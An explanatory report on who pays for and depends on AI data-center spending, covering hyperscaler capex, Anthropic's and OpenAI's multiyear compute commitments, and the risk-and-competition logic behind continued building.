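# Why AI companies and investors depend on continued data-center spending, and what that dependence does

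## Who pays for AI data centers and who depends on the spending

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. A few American technology companies pay for much of the construction. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on chips, servers, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2025, and they plan to spend well over $700 billion in 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of analyses by the non-profit research group Epoch AI. Many of the firms this money passes through have borrowed or signed long contracts on the assumption that more will follow.

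### From the customer to the chipmaker

Suppose a law firm pays for an AI assistant. The money goes first to an AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable models. The developer needs computing power to answer the firm's questions and to train its next model, and it rents much of that power, often under multiyear contracts. It may rent from a hyperscaler, one of the largest operators of cloud data centers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). It may also rent from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that mainly rents out AI chips and relies heavily on borrowing.

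The rent for data-center capacity varies greatly with the length of the contract. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, says one gigawatt rents for $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) checked that price against builders' disclosures and found that it matched contracts of three to six months. The rent on contracts of five years or longer is between a quarter and just under half of that price.

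The landlord spends its money on hardware and construction. In June 2026, the brokerage Bernstein estimated the cost of a data center built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* breaks down the estimate. Of each dollar, about 30 cents went to Nvidia's main processors, 24 cents to memory and storage, and 32 cents to land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment. The rest went to networking and other parts of the server racks. Power suppliers also earn money from the site, but mostly once the machines are running.

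The landlord has to pay the chipmaker and the builder long before the law firm's subscription has covered the cost, so lenders and shareholders provide the money in the meantime. Sometimes construction can start before the hyperscaler has paid anything. Morgan Stanley's analysts explain in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) that suppliers and data-center builders can borrow against a hyperscaler's long lease or purchase order.

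Real companies fit this chain only loosely. Meta builds largely for its own products and expects its Muse AI to become profitable once revenue has grown and running costs have fallen. Alphabet develops AI, rents out computing capacity and designs chips. More than 100 significant Google Cloud customers, including Anthropic and Apple, run AI on its processors, according to Subhani (2026) in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*. Chipmakers also invest in or lend to some of their own customers, so some of that money can return to them as chip sales.

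### Cash, profit and backlog

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that will last for years. The company's cash falls as soon as it pays, but accountants spread the asset's price over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. The part subtracted from profit each year is called depreciation. If a company buys $6 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years, its cash falls by $6 billion when it pays, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year.

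Alphabet usually depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years. This equipment took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The other 35% went to data centers, which Alphabet depreciates over seven to 40 years. Microsoft has moved further towards short-lived equipment. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that processors and similar hardware made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex in the same quarter, up from half of capex a year earlier. Companies depreciate this equipment faster than buildings, so spending on it reduces profit sooner.

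A company that is building heavily can therefore report healthy profits while spending more cash than it takes in. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, shows the difference. Alphabet's revenue grew by 25% in the third quarter, yet its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chip systems for sale. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow. Fitzgerald counts $62 billion of free cash flow for the four companies together over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Conversely, a company that stops buying servers stops losing cash almost at once but keeps charging depreciation on the old ones for years.

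Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Companies report it in their accounts as "remaining performance obligations". Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put the commercial part of its backlog at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year and more than seven times its total revenue for the quarter. The backlog is good evidence that customers have signed contracts, but weaker evidence of when they will pay or whether all of them will be able to.

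In November 2025, after a delay affecting one customer, CoreWeave slightly lowered its revenue forecast for the year and cut planned capex from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. The customer accepted a later schedule, so the full value of the contract stayed in the backlog. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, cited the growing backlog as a reason to more than double capex in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). A backlog is what a company's customers have committed to buy, and the company uses it to justify orders from its own suppliers. Adding the backlogs of developers' landlords to those of chipmakers would therefore count some of the same demand twice.

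### Plans for 2026 and promises beyond it

The four largest spenders raised their plans during 2026 and then, in October, left them roughly where they were. Fitzgerald gives these figures for the year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
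| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's cut does not reflect weaker demand. It expected outside suppliers to deliver some capacity late.

Other published totals for 2026 range from about $650 billion to about $1 trillion, and much of the difference comes from when they were published. In early February, the same four companies' forecasts added up to about $650 billion, the figure in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By the summer, the Financial Times put the total at $745 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Alphabet alone raised its forecast by $15 billion in July, from the $180–190 billion reported by S&P Global (2026).

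The total also depends on which companies are counted. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) includes Oracle and cites a projection of more than $700 billion, about 75% of it for AI. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives the highest figure, a consensus forecast of about $1 trillion for "hyperscalers". That is about $260 billion more than the four companies' own guidance. A difference in dates can't explain a gap that large, so the forecast probably covers more companies or a broader category of spending.

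Some capex figures include finance leases, under which a company takes equipment now and pays for it over several years. Accountants treat these leases much like purchases on credit. Microsoft counts them in its quarterly capex of $45.2 billion. That total can grow at a different pace from the cash Microsoft pays out, both because of the leases and because equipment arrives before payment is due. Amazon's $220 billion plan, by contrast, is for cash capex, although Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases.

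So even the four-company series mixes definitions a little. It also leaves out Oracle and the neoclouds, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI. For example, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Still, the series follows the same companies from quarter to quarter and is based on their own announcements. "Capex in 2026", with no other label, means this series and its range of $720–740 billion.

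The companies have promised to spend more in 2027 but have not given numbers. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion. SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that capex will rise from $405 billion in 2025 to roughly $750 billion in 2026 and close to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Even in this optimistic forecast, growth slows from about 85% in 2026 to about 60% in 2027, but few of the plans allow for a fall in spending itself.

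Beyond their annual budgets, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October 2026, according to Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of leases that have not begun and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Some of the leases run for 30 years.

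Part of the $3 trillion pays for consumer hardware and media content, and 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026) adds that the count omits existing leases and debt and uses a June figure for Microsoft. Two similar tallies from August, Morgan Stanley's of seven companies and the Wall Street Journal's of nine, also came to about $3 trillion, but the match is partly a coincidence because they cover different groups of companies.

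The commitments also can't simply be added to annual capex. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (凤凰网, 2026), in its account of the Journal's work, explains that an order for servers stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, when much of it becomes capex. A lease stays off until it begins. The nine companies' commitments were about five times their previous year's capex, a rough indication of how far ahead they have bought. They may not pay all of it, since large customers can try to renegotiate.

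### The price of a gigawatt

Companies measure data centers by the electrical power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In its newest estimate, from October 2026, Bernstein puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, according to *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元*, from the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). A site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin costs the most, and one with OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, costs less.

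Four months earlier, Bernstein had estimated that a Vera Rubin site would cost $47.3 billion. That included about $32 billion for roughly 3,557 racks (cabinets of servers) at $9.1 million each, and $15 billion for physical infrastructure. Bernstein has since lowered its estimate of the price per rack to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage. At the old number of racks, this accounts for about $5.6 billion of the reduction, so Bernstein must have lowered other inputs as well. Because the total changed by a sixth in one summer, the estimate needs a wide margin of error.

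Forecasters disagree partly because they use different units. Epoch AI puts a typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Server power excludes the electricity used for cooling and other machinery. Bernstein assumed in June that the racks draw 78% of a site's power, which would make Epoch AI's figure about $34 billion per gigawatt for the whole site, close to Bernstein's lower bound. Bloomberg Intelligence, in a brief summarised by IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026), thinks a site in Abilene, Texas could cost more than $30 billion. Nvidia's 2025 figure was much higher, at $50–60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Bernstein's explanation at the time, which was that Nvidia had later, more expensive generations of chips in mind. A range of $35–40 billion seems reasonable for now.

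Owners spend nearly all of this money before the first customer logs on. Spread evenly over six years, $39.5 billion comes to $6.6 billion a year, which is slightly too high because the buildings will outlast the servers. Electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Switching off an idle site saves little beyond that $1.3 billion, so the owner has good reason to rent out the chips even at a poor price. The long contracts that Cape Fear Advisors describes bring in between $10 billion and just under $20 billion per gigawatt each year. At the bottom of that range, the owner has perhaps $2 billion left after construction and electricity to cover interest, repairs and profit. This rough estimate suggests why an owner with large loans would fear a drop in rents.

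### What counts as dependence

A party depends on data-center spending if a slowdown in that spending would hurt its revenue, solvency or valuation. By this definition, a supplier is dependent whether the spending meets deep and lasting demand or is part of a bubble.

Chipmakers are the clearest example of this dependence because their customers' capital spending is their revenue. Subhani cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's designs still provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Neoclouds and builders with large debts could also become insolvent if spending fell. AI developers need new capacity to grow and must also pay for the capacity they have already reserved.

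Hyperscalers both pay for data centers and depend on the spending. A cut would quickly improve their free cash flow, and investors might welcome it, since Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it reported negative cash flow in October. But hyperscalers have also signed most of the commitments and told shareholders to expect growth from the new capacity. Amazon says its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, a claim it would have to withdraw if it stopped building.

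| Party | What it receives | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | AI services and cloud computing | Subscriptions and usage fees; in some cases multi-year cloud contracts |
| AI developers | Customers' payments, investors' money and computing power | Rent for computing power, often years ahead |
| Hyperscalers | Cloud revenue, or revenue from their own products | $720–740 billion of capex in 2026 (four companies); more than $3 trillion of future leases and orders (five companies, partly overlapping with capex) |
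| Neoclouds | Rent from developers and hyperscalers | Capacity on schedule; repayment of loans |
| Chipmakers | Payment for processors, memory and networking equipment | Delivery of hardware; orders with their own suppliers; in some cases finance for customers |
| Builders and power suppliers | Construction fees, rent and electricity payments | Finished sites and power connections; repayment of loans |
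| Lenders | Interest and repayment | Money they have advanced or agreed to advance |
| Shareholders | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Nothing further, once they have paid for their shares |

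## Why AI developers commit to computing power years ahead of revenue

AI developers commit to renting data centers that haven't been built yet, and builders and neoclouds borrow against those commitments. Most of the developers' own customers have promised them very little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this mismatch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed this prospectus on October 26, before its initial public offering, and amended it three times in November. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so its figures come mostly from press reports about its accounts and investor presentations.

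### Buildings, electricity and chips

A data center needs a building, electricity and chips, and it earns nothing until all three are in place. Anthropic arranges its computing power, or "compute", 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The wait is sometimes longer, as some of the leases Anthropic had signed by the end of June 2026 don't begin until 2028. In July it leased about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years. That space will be ready between late 2027 and early 2028, according to the landlord's filing, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

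AI developers sign early partly because construction takes time and partly because builders borrow against signed leases, so without a lease there may be no building. Power projects require even longer commitments, because a gas plant or a grid upgrade takes decades to pay for itself. Anthropic has therefore signed some power and data-center contracts for 20 years, with rents that rise annually. At some sites it will also pay for whatever gas the generators burn, with no cap on the price. In November it agreed to buy power-generation equipment for $3.4 billion, the largest such purchase by an AI company according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026).

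Anthropic can wait longer before choosing its chips because its software runs on hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It can lease a building now and fill it with whatever chips are available when the building is finished. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical site, so waiting postpones the larger part of the spending decision. The chip leases run for five years, so a 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of hardware.

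### What a shortage of compute costs

Every answer from Claude uses computing time, so Anthropic can't sell more than its servers can handle. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic tells investors that customers want more than it can supply and that it has underestimated its computing needs before.

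Training new models takes the same kind of computing capacity as serving customers. When demand jumps, a developer can move servers from research to customers, but its next model will then come later or be weaker. The developer may lose sales the following year as a result, because customers who pay by use can easily switch to a rival.

A developer that has ordered too little computing power can also rent more at short notice, but this can be expensive, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures from the first amendment to the company's prospectus. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts,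 which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations.

Anthropic doesn't publish the difference in price. But a saving of only 12% on the $5.0 billion would have erased the quarter's loss, which helps explain why the company now signs contracts so far ahead.

Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts its planned capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, nearly 10 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Drawing on reporting by the technology news site The Information, Parekh puts the gain from switching on capacity early at $1.3 billion for each month saved.

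### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times what it was a year earlier. The company says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Kahn's article repeats that claim, but it also gives half-year costs of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. Anthropic therefore made only about $1.35 of revenue per dollar of these combined costs.

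The lower figure is probably wrong. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year at $8.9 billion, so the research part of it can't be $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion most likely covers all research spending, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion for serving customers was nearly all compute, about $6.5 billion of compute went to research and other uses.

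The two-dollar claim comes from the second quarter alone. In those three months Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It was the company's best quarter so far by this measure. The first-quarter figures here come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year, and the money is in billions of dollars:

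| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 160% of revenue | 0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

So the claim is true of the second quarter, the last quarter covered by the October prospectus. But the third quarter had already ended with a lower ratio by the time Anthropic filed. The improvement since 2025 is still large.

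Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars in the first half for each dollar of the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. That ratio helps show whether an extra sale is profitable, but it is a poor guide to whether the company can pay the rent on its servers, because the contracts also cover servers used for research, and Anthropic has to keep training models to retain its customers.

### Contracts with suppliers and customers

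Many of Anthropic's supply contracts are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments to the three large cloud companies:

- Google: at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference.
- Amazon: at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, on similar terms. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right.
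- Microsoft: at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033. Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, or leave if Microsoft breaches the contract.

These minimums average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion more in computing power through 2029. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips and put them in buildings that partners run for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent on those five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest.

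At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion in fixed purchase commitments, excluding leases, but a backlog of only about $10.8 billion in customer contracts. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they can't cancel, which would move some of the risk to customers.

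So far, customers have used their freedom to buy more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. This is strong evidence of demand, and a large company that has built Claude into its work probably won't drop it overnight. But the retention figure covers a year in which businesses were adopting AI very quickly, and the same contracts would let them cut back just as quickly. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time. It also warns that it may have to lower its prices, in which case revenue could fall short of expectations even if usage kept rising.

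### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to about $900 billion. The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up different parts of the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reached roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic gave a total in the first amendment and raised it slightly in the second, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises.

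| Reported total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing from Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and smaller suppliers | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $530 billion | Data-center leases | Parekh |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements lasting one to 20 years, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
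| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases signed by the first amendment (November 2) | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same categories in the second amendment (November 10) | EconoTimes |

Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion of agreements in 2026, not by the end of 2025 as Forlini says. At the end of 2025, it had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

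The best figure for what Anthropic has signed is $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and supporting infrastructure. This excludes an estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips, which would take the total past $1 trillion. The contracts differ in how firmly they bind the company.

About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year's payments, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion.

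Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bill. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus favorably for this reason. The company had spent very little of the money it had raised, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz attributes its net loss of about $80 billion in the same period to an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to book a loss as the shares became more valuable.

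### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI began from a weaker position, spending $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors add that nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which sells compute to OpenAI and owns shares in it. Revenue exceeded OpenAI's target of $10 billion, so poor sales didn't cause the loss.

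In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Some of the 43% increase may come from a broader definition, because the July figure also covers "infrastructure". Over the same period, 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. That shortfall was $27 billion smaller than it had projected in May, because its partners were to finance much of the construction.

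OpenAI's capex is therefore small, at $46 million in the first quarter of 2026, less than that of the software company Salesforce. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March but about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of them for compute from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others. Anthropic's accounts look much the same; it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Investors can learn almost nothing about a developer's exposure from low capex, because the landlords report the construction as their capex and the developer mostly reports rent once the capacity is in use.

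OpenAI's sales have recovered since the summer. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter. But the adjusted operating loss also grew, to about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in, down from about $2.60 in 2025.

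Even current revenue can be hard to determine. In October OpenAI reported run-rate revenue (revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. The difference is larger than OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Investors have to start from figures like these when they judge whether OpenAI can pay for capacity in 2028.

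### What happens when growth falls short

Suppose a developer has revenue of 60 this year. For next year, it has committed to 90 of compute and expects 30 of other costs. It will spend 120 however much it sells, so it must double its revenue to break even.

Suppose it had ordered 60 units of compute instead. If each unit supports two units of revenue, roughly Anthropic's ratio in its best quarter, its revenue could not exceed 120.

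| Demand next year | Profit or loss with 90 of compute | Profit or loss with 60 of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Triples to 180 | +60 | +30 (sales stop at 120) |
| Doubles to 120 | 0 | +30 |
| Grows by half to 90 | −30 | 0 |

The larger order is better only if demand triples. In each of the other cases, it leaves the developer 30 worse off. Based on one year's profit alone, the developer should place the larger order only if it thinks demand is more likely than not to triple.

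But one year's profit doesn't show everything a developer loses by ordering too little. If demand triples after the smaller order, the developer turns away 60 of business, and some of those customers won't come back. It could instead rent another 30 of compute at short notice for double the price, or 60. Its profit would still be 30, but it would keep the customers. Anthropic seems to have made a similar choice in the third quarter. The smaller order would probably also leave less compute for training. A developer that can survive a bad year therefore has good reason to order more than the table suggests.

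Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a company that orders too little computing power may lose customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not have the revenue to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning slower growth than in about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers. This caution fits with the shortage that followed. However, Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then, and the remark doesn't show that it could pay for all of them if growth were that slow.

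Anthropic is in a safer position for the coming year than the developer in the example. It has $70.7 billion of commitments due, and its costs other than compute, excluding the donation charge, were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, for a total of about $93 billion. To cover this, revenue would have to rise 38% above its third-quarter pace, and it rose 47% in the third quarter alone. With no growth, the shortfall would be about $26 billion, or a fifth of the cash and investments Anthropic held in September.

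From late 2027, Anthropic would need about $140 billion of annual revenue, twice its third-quarter pace, to cover $117 billion a year of compute commitments and its other costs, if those stayed the same. It will probably need more, since other costs will grow and it may need compute beyond what it has already ordered. Revenue could reach that level quickly if it kept growing at close to the recent rate, but if growth stopped, the company would need to raise new money or change its contracts within a few years.

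A one-year delay in revenue growth would be enough to upset OpenAI's plan. The July presentation projected revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year on average. If growth paused in 2027 and then resumed, each year from 2027 on would bring in what OpenAI had expected a year earlier. Total revenue from 2027 to 2030 would be $314 billion lower, whatever path it took in between, because OpenAI would lose the $350 billion year and gain a second $36 billion year. If OpenAI couldn't reduce its costs, the cash shortfall would grow from $278 billion to about $592 billion. In practice it could cut some spending on staff and marketing, but compute is the largest part of the plan and much of it is already under contract.

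### Cancelling or reselling capacity

These commitments may be less rigid than their totals suggest. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029, or about $45 billion over the full term. But Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the remaining three months.

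Kahn's figures count the whole $120.5 billion of SpaceX deals as committed spending. If the later SpaceX agreements have the same 90-day clause, about an eighth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion could be optional, but their terms may differ. The clause is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX could take the capacity back during a shortage.

The large cloud contracts give developers much less room to cut back. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered on time, but that doesn't help if the servers arrive on schedule and demand is too low. It owes Google and Amazon the minimum even if it uses less. A supplier might still agree to easier terms if the alternative were a bankrupt customer, and a developer as large as Anthropic would have some bargaining power.

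A developer might also rent out its spare capacity, if its contracts allow it. Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, so a company with a long lease might even profit from subletting for a few months. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, already has Anthropic as a large tenant in its own data centers. As long as compute is scarce, ordering too much may not cost a developer very much.

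Whether renting out spare capacity works depends on why it is spare. If Anthropic's customers had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more servers and might well rent Anthropic's. If businesses everywhere were buying less AI than developers had expected, several developers would be trying to rent out capacity at once, and short-term rents would fall just as the sites ordered in 2026 were opening.

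## Why cloud companies keep building when returns are uncertain

If AI developers have ordered too much computing power, cloud companies will own many of the unused data centers. Cloud executives have publicly discussed that possibility for years and have kept building. They argue that having too little capacity would cost them more than having too much, and that customers are already waiting for the capacity they are adding.

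### The case executives make

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on a July 23, 2024 earnings call that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could use surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. On October 29, 2025, he told investors that if demand came late, Meta would use the extra servers for its existing business and, in the worst case, slow new construction for a while.

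Microsoft and Amazon talk more about customers they can't yet serve. On October 29, 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said she had expected supply to catch up with demand, but it hadn't. A day later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was making money from new capacity as fast as it added it. Hood was still describing a shortage on October 28, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

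A shortage justifies building enough to end it. The risk of missing future demand can justify building well beyond that, even if the demand will probably never arrive, as long as missing it would be expensive enough. The argument from risk is also harder to check, because nobody can observe the customers a company would have lost by building less.

### When the risk argument works

Let p be the chance that demand turns out to be high. A company should build if:

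p × (loss from underbuilding) > (1 − p) × (loss from overbuilding)

Suppose that turning customers away would cost a company 300 and idle capacity would cost it 100. If p is the probability that demand fills the new capacity, building pays when 300p is greater than 100(1 − p), which is true whenever p exceeds 25%. A company could therefore be right to build even if it thinks demand will probably disappoint.

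The loss of 100 assumes that the surplus is useful for something. Say the extra capacity costs 300, and the company can recover 200 by using it for other work or renting it out cheaply. The less it can recover, the more confident it needs to be:

| Recovered from surplus capacity | Loss from overbuilding | Building pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 25% |
| 100 | 200 | 40% |
| 0 | 300 | 50% |

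Alphabet and Meta can move spare servers to search, video or advertising. CoreWeave has no such business and would have to accept whatever rent it could get, so it needs a higher chance of strong demand than they do to justify building. Even Alphabet should be careful about how much it expects to recover, because it would need another use for the capacity only if demand were weak, and its rivals would then have spare servers too. Pichai's point about reuse is more convincing for buildings and power connections, which last for decades, than for the servers that make up most of the cost.

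Companies also decide how much to build. With the same losses for each unit of capacity, a company should keep adding units until the chance of needing one more falls to 25%. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A company that follows this rule will have some idle capacity about three-quarters of the time. Dario Amodei said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, which is far less aggressive.

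Cloud companies have reported shortages of computing capacity rather than idle capacity. Demand may have repeatedly exceeded their forecasts, or they may have wanted to build more but couldn't get the chips and electricity. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that supply limits caused at least part of the shortage.

A company can also wait until it knows more. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that when an investment is irreversible, waiting can be better even if investing now looks profitable. Suppose p is 30%, and a company that waits a year loses 50 of business if demand is high. Its expected loss from waiting is 15, compared with 70 if it builds now and 90 if it never builds. But if a rival signs up the customers during that year, waiting might cost 250 instead of 50. The expected loss from waiting would then be 75, and the company should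 build now.

### Building because rivals build

A game with two companies shows how competition can lead both to build more than they would like. Each company either holds back or builds, and each cell gives the first company's profit followed by its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **Company builds** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival holds back, the company earns 8 by building and 5 by holding back. If the rival builds, it earns 3 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice. Both companies therefore build and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had held back.

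Cloud companies couldn't easily agree to hold back, because competitors that agree to limit capacity risk breaking antitrust law. If they faced the same choice every year, they might hold back without an agreement. Suppose each of two companies holds back until the other builds, and then builds every year from then on. A company that builds first earns 8 that year and 3 a year afterwards, instead of 5 every year. Restraint is worthwhile if each company values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. That condition is fairly easy to meet for two companies that can see what the other is doing. Restraint is harder for cloud companies because there are more than two of them and they can order capacity privately, years before it opens.

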